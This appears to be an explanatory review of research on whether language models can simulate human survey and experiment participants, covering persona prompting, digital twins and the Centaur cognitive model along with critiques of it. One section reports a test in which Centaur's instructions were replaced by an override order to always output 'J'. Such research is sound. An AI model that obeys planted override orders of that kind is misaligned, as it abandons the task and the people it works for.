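The census study undermines surveys of models without a persona more than it undermines persona prompting. A base model asked for its sex has no correct answer to give, and an even split is a reasonable guess about an unknown writer. But the models also split evenly on whether that writer had just given birth, which shows that they were not using what they had presumably learned about the population.

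### Simulating whole experiments

Surveys may be easier to simulate than experiments. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) observe in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* that the internet is full of text linking political opinions to demographic traits. Experiments often measure what people do, which can differ from what they say. Aher and colleagues used OpenAI models to simulate four classic experiments, and varied the simulated participants by surname and title ("Mr" or "Ms").

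In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject unfair ones. Small models accepted all offers at about the same rate. The largest model in this test followed the human pattern closely over 10,000 pairs of names, rarely accepting $1 and almost always accepting $5 or more. It also accepted $2 offers about 60% of the time when a woman made them to a man, and 20% when a man made them to a woman. Human studies have also reported gender differences, but the differences are inconsistent.

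The second simulation reproduced the difficulty people have with sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The third simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter ordered each participant to give a person in another room increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. After the 20th shock, the victim pounded on the wall and stopped answering. Twenty-six of the 40 participants continued to the 30th and last shock.

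The model wrote what the participant did at each step, and a second prompt classified that action as giving the shock or refusing. The program then added the experimenter's next instruction. This was a generative test, because the only earlier actions in the model's input were its own. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the end. With such small samples, the difference between 75% and Milgram's 65% could easily be due to chance.

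To guard against contamination, Aher and colleagues also wrote 24 new sentences for the grammar test and a new scenario about obeying destructive orders. They concluded that the largest model reproduced the known findings in these first three experiments.

The fourth simulation failed unexpectedly, because its answers were more accurate and more uniform than people's. Groups often estimate quantities well because individual errors cancel out. In 1907 Francis Galton reported 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. The median was within 1% of the true weight, but the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. Aher and colleagues asked their simulated people ten general-knowledge questions, such as the melting point of aluminium. With davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer was exactly right and the middle half of the answers were identical, so most of the simulated participants gave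 aluminium's melting point correctly as 660 °C.

Real crowds are not that accurate, because most people don't know the answers. Aher and colleagues call this a hyper-accuracy distortion. They suspect that training models to be truthful caused it, since earlier models did not show it. When they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who thinks about travelling to the moon, the child worked out on her fingers and toes that a car would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days. A tutoring program that overestimated children this much would be poor at predicting where they need help.

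Peter Park, Philipp Schoenegger and Chongyang Zhu found a similar loss of variation in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (2024). They used davinci-003 to repeat 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated published psychology experiments with thousands of people. In six of the 14 studies, the model gave the same answer so consistently that the researchers could not run the planned analysis. In the other eight, it reproduced 37.5% of the original results and 37.5% of the Many Labs 2 results.

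The same paper reports a large order effect. Davinci-003 described itself as conservative 99.6% of the time when the political options were in one order, and as liberal 99.3% of the time when the order was reversed. Both the "liberals" and the "conservatives" gave moral answers typical of the political right. People's politics and moral views usually go together, so a researcher who asked only about politics would have been badly misled about the simulated participants.

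Later models did better at reproducing the direction of effects. Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou simulated 154 experiments with GPT-4 in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024). GPT-4 reproduced 76% of 618 main effects, which are differences caused by a single factor. It reproduced only 47% of 138 interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a discount might increase sales to new customers but not to regular ones.

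GPT-4's effects were usually larger than the original ones, and only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size. It produced a significant effect in 71.6% of the cases where the original study had found none. A researcher who used GPT-4 to test for effects would therefore find them much too often.

Loss of variation probably explains part of this, because a smaller standard deviation inflates standardised effects, as it did with GPT-4o's ratings of Putin. It also lets trivial differences reach statistical significance more easily. But loss of variation cannot explain the cases where GPT-4's responses showed an effect in the opposite direction.

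In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer tested whether GPT-4 could tell which treatments work better than others. They collected 70 survey experiments on American samples, with 476 treatment effects and more than 100,000 participants. GPT-4 read the material from each condition and answered as people with various demographic profiles. The researchers averaged the simulated answers in each condition and took the difference between the averages as the predicted effect.

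GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as good as forecasts by people. For studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, the correlation was 0.90, so remembered results cannot explain the success. GPT-4 could still have learned from older studies what kinds of message tend to persuade Americans, which is also how a human expert would make such a forecast.

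These results are compatible with those of Cui and colleagues. Doubling every prediction does not change a correlation, and Hewitt and colleagues also found that GPT-4 tended to overestimate effects. A model can therefore rank treatments well even if it is poor at determining whether any of them works.

### From groups to individuals

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person, built from information about that person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park, Carolyn Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer first spoke with each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The researchers then put each transcript into a model's prompt and had the model answer survey questions as that person. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a large American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

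People do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers had the participants repeat the survey two weeks later. They divided each simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = (share of answers the simulation got right) / (share of answers the person repeated)

If a person repeats 80% of their answers when asked again and the simulation gets 68% right, its normalised accuracy is 0.85, which was the average in the study. Simulations based only on demographic details reached about 0.71, so the interview improved accuracy, but simulations could achieve much of the score without it.

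The interview can improve the model's predictions for reasons that have little to do with simulating a mind. If someone mentions that she sings in her church choir every Sunday, any careful reader can predict her answer to a question about church attendance. The model may also infer less obvious answers, as a friend would after a long conversation, but a friend can correctly predict how someone will vote without reasoning the way that person did.

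Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected a similar resource, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and economic choices. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues, compared people with their digital twins in 19 new studies. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but twins based only on demographic details did just as well. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only about 0.2, although detailed personal information improved it.

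Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because they measure different things. Suppose five people rate a product 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, which is 4.

| | Answers | Average error | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | | | |
| Twins A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.4 | 90% | None |
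| Twins B | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 1 | 75% | 1 |

Twins A are more accurate and predict the average perfectly, but they contain no information about who liked the product more. Twins B are always a point too low, but they correctly rank people by how much they liked it. Twins A are therefore better for a company forecasting sales, and Twins B for one deciding which customers to recommend the product to.

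Peng and colleagues' digital twins did better on questions about personality and social life than on questions about politics. They were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. The weaker political result is compatible with GPT-3's success at predicting votes, because predicting a strong partisan's vote is much easier than predicting how one Democrat differs from another.

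In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff compared the answers of 2,000 American adults with those of a matched synthetic sample, using questions that other researchers had submitted. They report that the simulated answers did not reproduce human response patterns on either political or non-political questions. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, published this report too.

### Predicting an average without simulating anyone

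In August 2026, TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reported that GPT-4 had predicted people's answers to a personality test before anyone took it. The underlying paper is *Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models* by Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy, published in *iScience*, according to The Jerusalem Post.

In one study, researchers had GPT-4 write two questionnaires, one based on the DSM-5, the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, and the other on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 then estimated the average score for each question on a five-point scale, and 600 people answered both questionnaires. The correlation between the estimated and actual averages was 0.71 for the DSM-5 questions and 0.85 for the astrology questions. GPT-4 also estimated how strongly the answers to different questions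 would be related, and the correlation between these estimates and the actual values was 0.74 for the DSM-5 questions and 0.69 for the astrology questions.

The headline could suggest that GPT-4 guessed the answers of 600 individuals, but it made one estimate per question and none per person. A person's answer to a question is the sum of two parts:

answer = average for the question + that person's difference from the average

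Individual differences from the average add up to zero over the whole group. Someone can therefore predict the average without knowing anything about those differences, just as an insurance company can predict how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

The wording of a question is often a good clue to its average answer. Most people will agree more with "I usually keep my promises" than with "I often break things when I am angry". A model could predict this from how people describe themselves in text, or from the published results of similar questionnaires. The wording also gives some indication of which answers go together, since people who agree that they worry a lot will probably agree that they often feel tense. As with the moral ratings, a few very desirable and very undesirable statements can produce a high correlation between the model's answers and people's,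 even if the model gets the smaller differences between statements wrong.

Such predictions depend little on understanding individuals, as the astrology questionnaire shows. GPT-4 predicted its average answers better than those of the DSM-5 questionnaire, even though answers to questions meant to measure the same trait correlated less strongly. The answers formed groups that resembled established dimensions of personality rather than those astrology predicts. Monsa and colleagues caution that predicting average answers does not show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

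In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) also used AI to predict correlations between personality questions without simulating respondents. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a specialised network called PersonalityMap all did better than the vast majority of laypeople and academic experts. The forecasts are impressive, but human experts do the same task by thinking about people in general, not by simulating hundreds of individual respondents.

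A simulated sample has to meet a stricter standard than a forecast of an average. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, argue that simulated personality data should reproduce the variation between people and the relationships between their traits, as well as plausible scores. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* reports that GPT-4o reproduced known differences in personality between men and women and between academic fields, but also scored high on a scale designed to detect people who present themselves too favourably.

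Group forecasts can still help researchers make a first selection, as in the earlier example of choosing mildly bad acts from a long list. If a health agency has 40 messages encouraging people to get vaccinated and can afford to test eight, a model only has to rank them better than chance to improve on a random choice. Argyle and colleagues also suggest using models to try out different wordings and decide which relationships to study more closely. Their first study cost $29 to run on GPT-3.

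Researchers can also use a small human sample to correct a model's predictions. If they have 300 candidate survey questions, they could give a random 50 to people and compare the average answers with the model's predictions. If the model's predictions are 0.3 points too high on average, they can subtract 0.3 from its predictions for the other 250. Predictions for particular questions will still have errors, but researchers can estimate the typical size of those errors from the 50 questions they tested. The correction applies only to the population that the human sample came from, and it cannot add differences between individuals that the model didn't produce.

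## How Centaur was built and what it predicts

Persona prompting changes only the text a language model receives. Researchers can also change the model itself by training it on records of what people did in experiments. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz proposed this in *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2024). In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur by applying the idea to 160 experiments at once.

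### Psych-101

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Binz and colleagues looked for experiments with public data on every single choice that they could write out as text without losing much information. They transcribed the experiments by hand. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, with the instructions, the choices and the outcomes in order. This condensed example follows one of their slot-machine transcripts, with the participant's key presses in bold:

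> There are two slot machines, B and C, and you will play them many times. Each play may add or subtract points. Your goal is to finish with as many points as you can.
>
> You press **C**: −8 points.
>
> You press **B**: 0 points.
>
> You press **B**: 1 point.

Other participants chose between gambles, memorised letters, forecast the weather from tarot cards or picked the odd one out of three objects. Most of the material concerns learning and decision-making, and some experiments are far larger than others. *Centaur*, the preprint of the paper (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), lists about 1.5 million choices from a balloon game, or 14% of the total. Players press one key to pump up a balloon, earning a point each time, and another key to collect their points before it bursts. Most presses are pumps, which makes them easy to predict.

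### Training on the choices alone

Centaur started as Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion adjustable numbers. Most of these numbers belong to large tables called weight matrices, and each layer of the model multiplies its input by such matrices. Binz and colleagues left the original matrices unchanged and added two much smaller ones beside each, a technique called low-rank adaptation:

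Y = XW + s × XL₁L₂

X is the input to a layer, Y is its output and W is the original matrix. L₁ and L₂ are the new matrices, and s scales their contribution to Y. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. L₁ has 8,192 rows and 8 columns, and L₂ has 8 rows and 8,192 columns, so together they contain about 131,000. Over the whole model, the new matrices added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number.

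The training program went through Psych-101 once, which took about five days on one graphics processor. Longer training led to overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training data that do not carry over to new data. The program used the same penalty as for a base model but counted it only for the participants' responses. In the example above, it would adjust the new matrices to make C, B and B more likely and ignore how well the model predicted the instructions and payouts.

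Binz and colleagues also tested three versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions and reasoning. None predicted people better than the original Llama, so Centaur's improvement came from training on human choices rather than from fine-tuning in general.

### The theories Centaur competed with

The researchers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 domain-specific cognitive models, most of them small formula-based theories of one kind of task. For most slot-machine tasks they used the Rescorla–Wagner rule, named after the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner. The rule assumes that people keep an estimate V of what each machine pays and move it towards each new payout r:

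new V = old V + α × (r − old V)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. Suppose the participant in the transcript starts with an estimate of 0 for both machines and has a learning rate of 0.25. Losing 8 points on machine C lowers its estimate to 0 + 0.25 × (−8 − 0) = −2, while the estimate for B stays at 0. A second formula turns the estimates into probabilities:

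P(B) = exp(a × V_B) / [exp(a × V_B) + exp(a × V_C)]

The number a is how strongly the person favours the machine with the higher estimate. If a is 0.3, the model gives B a probability of 0.65 on the next round. The participant pressed B, so the negative log-likelihood for that choice is 0.44. The version in the comparison also had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises and allowed for a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

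For gambles, the researchers used a form of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Each additional unit gained or lost matters less than the one before, and people treat probabilities as higher or lower than they are. In one Psych-101 transcript, the participant chooses 3 certain points over an 80% chance of 4, although the gamble is worth 3.2 points on average. The theory predicts this choice if a payout's value to the person is its square root, because the gamble is then worth 0.8 × √4 = 1.6 and the certain payout √3 ≈ 1.73.

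The two-step task with spaceships and aliens can reveal two ways of learning. Suppose a ship takes its rare route and the player finds treasure. A model-free learner takes the same ship again. A model-based learner tends to switch, as GPT-3 did, because the other ship usually flies to the planet with the treasure. The standard cognitive model of the task mixes the two:

value of a ship = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

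A player whose weight w is near 1 plans with the routes in mind, while one whose weight is near 0 mostly repeats what worked.

For six tasks, including recalling strings of digits and pressing a key only for a certain colour, the rival "cognitive model" was a table of how likely people are to press each key when a given key is correct, rather than a theory in this sense. If Centaur predicts better than such a table, it has captured more than average error rates, but it has not outperformed a theory of memory.

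### Predicting new participants

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested its predictions on the other 10%. The table gives the average error over 992,867 choices. The last column shows the single probability that would produce the same average error if a model gave it to every actual choice.

| | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
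| Centaur | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Cognitive models | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Llama | 0.58 | 0.56 |

In the preprint, Centaur predicted people's behavior better than Llama did in every experiment, and better than the cognitive models did in all but one.

| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Choices between gambles | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Smaller reward soon or larger one later | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
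| Odd one out of three objects | 0.81 | 1.14 | 0.83 |
| Balloon game | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Grammar judgement | 1.44 | 1.99 | 1.41 |

Guessing scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three, so Llama did worse than guessing on the delayed-rewards and odd-one-out tasks. Fine-tuning greatly improved both scores, but on the odd-one-out task the cognitive model was almost as good as Centaur. The model that beat Centaur on grammar judgement was just a table of how likely each answer was at each point in the experiment.

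Centaur could also use more information about each person than some of the models it was compared with. Every cognitive model had a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could adapt to the earlier part of a person's session. For example, someone who has taken the smaller, earlier reward ten times in a row will probably take it again, but a formula based on everyone's average patience cannot use those choices to predict the next one.

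Binz and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling for the experiments on gambles and delayed rewards, which is the best score any model should be able to reach given how inconsistent people are. Centaur exceeded it by a wide margin, which was possible because the estimate ignores patterns that run from one choice to the next. When Centaur had to predict each choice without the earlier ones, it only matched the cognitive models and reached about half of the ceiling. Its lead in these two experiments therefore came from using the person's earlier choices, which is a useful ability but not a better account of how people weigh money, risk and time.

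The researchers also checked whether Llama had memorised the experiments during its original training. Their method measures how quickly a text becomes predictable to a model, since a model can predict a memorised passage almost perfectly after a few words. They found no evidence of memorisation. But they tested only the text before the first human choice, so Llama could still have learned from articles and textbooks how people usually behave in such tasks.

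### New stories, new options and a new subject

When Centaur predicts new participants in familiar experiments, it could be relying on details of those experiments. Binz and colleagues therefore tested it on three other experiments, each less like its training data than the one before.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
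| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The first test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets but kept the structure of the problem. Centaur's error was almost as low as with the familiar story, so its success did not depend on the words "spaceship" and "alien". This is evidence against simple recall of the training transcripts, but it does not distinguish between the other explanations for why Centaur matches human behavior.

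The second test, Maggie's farm, added a third option to the horizon task, the two-machine game that Binz and Schulz had given to GPT-3. Psych-101 includes games with two options and some with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model did little better than guessing, which scores 1.10. However, the researchers used parameters from the two-machine game without refitting them. Those parameters transferred badly, but the same theory might have done much better with parameters fitted to three machines.

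The third test used questions based on the Law School Admission Test. Binz and colleagues had deliberately excluded studies of logical reasoning from Psych-101, although it includes problems about probability and causes. They had no cognitive model to compare with Centaur, because nothing in the training data was similar enough to fit one. Centaur's score corresponds to a typical probability of 0.19 for the participant's answer, compared with 0.15 for Llama. Fine-tuning on other tasks therefore improved predictions of people's answers to logic questions too, but Centaur's predictions were still far from certain.

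Six further tests covered moral dilemmas, economic games and other material absent from Psych-101. Centaur did significantly better than Llama in all but one, a task that required a long sequence of decisions (p = 0.144). Binz and colleagues also trained a smaller version, Minitaur, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. It predicted people well in experiments close to its training data but was less reliable on new ones. This suggests that Centaur's ability to generalise depends partly on what the larger Llama had already learned from text.

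### Response times and brain activity

People usually take longer to respond when they are less certain what to do. Hick's law states this as a linear relationship between response time and entropy (H), which the census study used in a rescaled form:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Binz and colleagues calculated the entropy of each model's predictions and used it to predict nearly four million human response times. Their statistical model explained 87% of the variation with Centaur's entropies, 77% with those of the cognitive models and 75% with Llama's. These percentages include variation that the statistical model attributes to baseline differences, such as some people being slower than others, so entropy alone explains less. The result is still informative because Centaur was not trained to predict response times.

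The researchers also used the models' internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer tested (p ≤ 0.001), though the correlations plotted in the paper are only about 0.2 to 0.4. Centaur's predictions were best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press the keys. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's ability to predict choices may explain this. In a second analysis, of five people reading sentences, fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), which was not significant at any single layer.

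### Playing the games alone

Binz and colleagues also ran three generative tests, which they describe as a much stronger challenge. In the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points and people 52.78. A statistical test indicated that the two averages differed by less than three points. Centaur tried the less familiar machine about as often as people do when the information could help later, which GPT-3 had not done.

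In the two-step task, some of Centaur's simulated runs looked purely model-based, some purely model-free and others mixed, as with human players. Centaur thus reproduced differences between people that the simulated survey respondents often lacked. Because Psych-101 contains both of these tasks, the simulations do not show whether Centaur could play an unfamiliar game the way people do.

The third test used four economic games in which participants had to predict what another player would do. The other player was either a person or an artificial agent whose choices had matching statistics. Centaur predicted the human players with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%. People in the original study also found the artificial players harder to predict, so Binz and colleagues count this failure as human-like. The 64% quoted in the press is Centaur's accuracy in this test, not its accuracy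 in predicting human decisions in general.

On CogBench, a benchmark based on seven psychology experiments, Centaur was closer to human behaviour than Llama was on all ten measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Other researchers have since found that Centaur fails in some tasks and simulations that the published tests did not cover.

### A readable model of product choice

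Accurate predictions can help psychologists even if psychologists can't tell how the model makes them. Binz and colleagues showed this using an existing experiment in which fewer than 100 people chose between two products. Four experts had rated each product 1 (positive) or 0 (not positive). The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The original study considered three strategies, all of which involve multiplying the ratings by weights and choosing the product with the higher total.

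| Strategy | Weights for experts 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Equal weighting | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Take the best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

The take-the-best strategy always chooses the product favored by the most reliable expert who rates the two products differently, because each expert's weight is larger than the combined weights of all less reliable experts.

The researchers gave the transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, a language model designed for step-by-step reasoning, and asked it to explain the participants' strategies. One explanation combined two of the known strategies in a new way. The person chooses the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follows the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and compared it with the others using the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

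AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

L is the probability that a model gives to all the observed choices together, and k is the number of parameters fitted to the data. Lower scores are better. Each extra parameter adds two points, so it lowers the score only if it improves the fit by more than that. The new rule scored 181.7, better than all three original strategies, but Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule had evidently missed a pattern in the choices.

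To find what the rule missed, the researchers inspected the ten choices where Centaur's predictions most outperformed the rule's. In one of them, experts 1 and 4 liked product A, while experts 2, 3 and 4 liked product B. The rule predicts B, which has three positive ratings to A's two, but the participant chose A. In these ten choices, people preferred the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

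Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend:

weights = σ × take-the-best weights + (1 − σ) × equal weights

If σ is 0.9, product A scores 1.21 and product B 1.09, so the formula favours A, as the participant did. If only expert 1 had liked A and the other three had liked B, A would score 1.00 and B 1.09. A person with this σ follows the best expert against two others but not against three. The blend had an AIC of 71.7, so it fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and anyone can see from the formula how it works.

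The researchers conclude that people combined simple rules rather than following the weighted-adding strategy. But this combination is also a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21 when σ is 0.9. It differs from the original strategy in how steeply the weights fall. The choices alone cannot show whether someone combines two rules or trusts the best expert much more than the others.

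The researchers used Centaur to identify which choices a better theory should be able to predict. Centaur didn't need to share any mechanism with the participants, because the method needs only an accurate predictor. The researchers still had to notice what the choices had in common and write the formula.

### What the authors claim about theory

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, a single account of abilities such as learning, memory and decision-making, which the psychologist Allen Newell called for in 1990. They call Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition" and compare its results to winning sixteen "cognitive decathlons", contests in which models compete across ten experiments. They leave it to future research to "translate this domain-general computational model into a unified theory of human cognition".

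Critics have read a stronger claim into the work. Da Pelo and colleagues say that Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory and treat its match with behaviour as a sign that it is aligned with human mechanisms. The preprint gives this reading some support. In it, Binz and colleagues check Centaur against Newell's twelve criteria for a theory of cognition and count nine as fulfilled. One of the nine is that the model could be realised in a brain, for which their evidence is that Centaur's internal activity predicts brain activity. They admit a clear gap between Centaur's architecture and the brain, and make no claims about how human behaviour develops or evolved. The press release from Helmholtz Munich, the lead author's institute, goes further than the paper in its title, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

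Centaur's developers leave the question of mechanism largely to future work. They suggest studying how Centaur represents knowledge and processes information, then using the findings to form hypotheses about people and testing these in new experiments. They also propose training models with different architectures from scratch on Psych-101 to see which kind best describes human information processing.

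Psych-101 draws mainly on Western, educated populations, excludes experiments that cannot be written as text, and mostly lacks details, such as age and personality, that would help a model capture differences between people. Binz and colleagues planned to keep extending the dataset, and a larger successor, Psych-201, followed in 2026.

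## Tests of Centaur by its critics

Binz and colleagues released Centaur publicly with their preprint, so other researchers could run experiments on it. Most critics accept that the model predicts people's choices well, but they doubt that it does so by understanding the tasks. They have looked for situations in which it stops behaving like a person.

### Recall of 256 digits

In a digit-span test, a participant reads a list of digits and repeats it from memory. People usually manage about seven. A team led by Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol gave Centaur much longer lists, and it recalled up to 256 digits, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a news article from *Science*. In a reaction-time test, the team could also prompt the model to respond in 1 millisecond. People need about 200 milliseconds just to press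 a key when a light comes on.

Peters (2025), in *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 18*, summarises a revised version of the team's paper and gives a lower figure of 64 digits for the longest lists Centaur recalled perfectly. Centaur also either reproduced a list in full or lost it entirely, whereas people who fail usually get many of the digits right and drop or swap a few. This difference in errors is better evidence against a shared memory mechanism than the length of the lists, since a few people with trained memories can also recall 64 digits.

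Centaur can recall so much because its input contains the whole list, and nothing in the model restricts it to copying only as much as a person could remember. Peters notes that Centaur had predicted human answers in digit-span experiments better than the rival model did, but only for lists of a certain length. Centaur's training data presumably contained few lists much longer than people can remember, and so few examples of people failing to recall them.

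In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that Binz and colleagues never gave Centaur a severe test, which is one that a model would probably fail unless it resembled people in the relevant respect. Predicting the recall of short lists is a mild test, because a model with a perfect memory would be right most of the time.

The reaction-time result is weaker evidence than the memory result. Centaur produces text, so the 1 millisecond was presumably a number in that text, not a measured delay. According to Peters, the team also instructed the model to have a perfect memory. A text about a participant with a perfect memory would naturally continue with perfect recall, but a real person given that instruction would still forget. Binz and colleagues had claimed that Centaur could simulate human behaviour in any experiment described in natural language, which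 includes experiments with strange instructions.

### Patterns in the sequence of choices

When Centaur predicts a choice, its input usually includes all the participant's earlier choices. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested the effects of this history separately from those of the task description. Centaur outperformed the domain-specific cognitive models even without a task description. On other tasks, it underperformed when the researchers removed the earlier choices. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from sequential dependencies, or links between a person's choice and the choices before it.

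For example, a participant might press J, J, J, F, F, F, F, J, J. Someone who knows nothing about the game can see that this person tends to repeat the last key, and can predict the next press better than chance. Xie and Zhu call such a prediction a shortcut because it may not depend on what the participant was trying to do.

Binz and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. In their experiments on gambles and delayed rewards, Centaur matched the cognitive models but did not outperform them when it had to predict each choice without seeing the earlier ones.

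However, sequential dependencies are a real part of human behaviour. People repeat choices both out of habit and because of what they have learned. A run of Js in a slot-machine game may mean that J has been paying well, in which case a model that relies on the run is using the results of the person's learning without representing the payouts. The choices alone do not show how much of a run is habit and how much is learning.

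Binz and colleagues did not fit the cognitive models to each participant separately, as psychologists usually do. If doing so closed most of the gap between those models and Centaur, Centaur's lead would have come mainly from adapting to individuals. A large remaining gap would mean that Centaur's predictions draw on patterns in the choices that the theories do not capture.

### An order to answer "J"

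Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether the model depends on the instructions at all. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had captured human behaviour best. The transcripts of these tasks mark the participant's choices with angle brackets. They removed parts of the text, or replaced the instructions with an order that began "You must always output the character J", which applied wherever the opening brackets appeared and overrode all other rules.

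| Condition | What the input contained | Tasks on which Centaur beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Instructions and record of the session | 4 of 4 |
| Instruction-free | Record of the session | 4 of 4 |
| Misleading instruction | Order to answer J, and record of the session | 4 of 4 |
| Context-free | The choices alone | 2 of 4 |

Centaur's predictions were significantly worse in all three altered conditions than with the original text. When the instructions were missing or misleading, it outperformed the original Llama on only two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

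Neuroscience News and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* both reported that the new instruction was "Please choose option A", but in the published paper it concerned the letter J. Live Science also reported that Centaur went on choosing the correct answers. Liu and Ding measured the probability that Centaur gave to each participant's actual choice, right or wrong, rather than counting correct answers.

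That measure makes results from the misleading instruction to always press J hard to interpret, because participants never received the instruction and often pressed other keys. If someone pressed J in half the rounds, a model that obeyed the instruction and always gave J a probability of 0.99 would have an average error of 2.31, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two keys. Centaur could therefore have passed this test of understanding only by predicting the person much worse than chance. It had been trained to predict what participants do, whatever their instructions. A human reader who saw the instruction followed by twenty rounds of mixed choices would also stop expecting a J every time.

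Removing the instructions still leaves the payouts or other feedback in the record of the session. Someone who reads that a person pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and lost nothing, can work out roughly what the game is.

The context-free condition is harder to explain in this way. On two tasks, Centaur outperformed theories that used all the information about the task, even though it was given only a string of letters recording past choices. For those participants, the string evidently contained a lot of information that the theories left out. Centaur did better still with the full text, so it also uses other information when it is available. Above-chance prediction from past choices shows that a model can score well without understanding the task, but not that a model that scores well has failed to understand it.

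A clearer test would give Centaur and people the same order to answer J, and would have Centaur play alone so that no human choices contradicted the order. Bowers's team and Liu and Ding criticise Centaur for opposite reasons. Bowers's team found that it followed instructions very few people could follow, such as remembering 256 digits, while Liu and Ding found that it failed to keep pressing J when told to, which nearly everyone can do. Both results make sense if Centaur continues a text about a participant, because a description of a perfect memory makes perfect recall likely and a record of mixed key presses makes an unbroken run of Js unlikely.

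Live Science describes the problem as overfitting, even though Centaur also predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data. Ding says this can happen because new data can contain the same shortcuts as the training data, in which case the usual test on new participants does not detect the problem. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that testing four tasks did not refute the research programme, but that Liu and Ding had done enough to "shift the burden of proof". Centaur's developers had not responded to Live Science's questions about the findings when the article was published.

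### A test on computer programmers

In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on nine published studies in which people read short pieces of computer code. Participants, for example, worked out what the code would print, looked for errors or rated how readable it was. The researchers wrote the studies out as text in the style of Psych-101 and compared Centaur's predictions with Llama's.

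Centaur's average error was 1.63 and Llama's was 1.85. Centaur predicted people significantly better in seven of the nine studies, Llama did slightly better in one, and the remaining study showed no significant difference. The overall effect was small (Cohen's d = 0.17). The significance tests treated every response as independent, although many came from the same person, so the p-values overstate how certain the results are.

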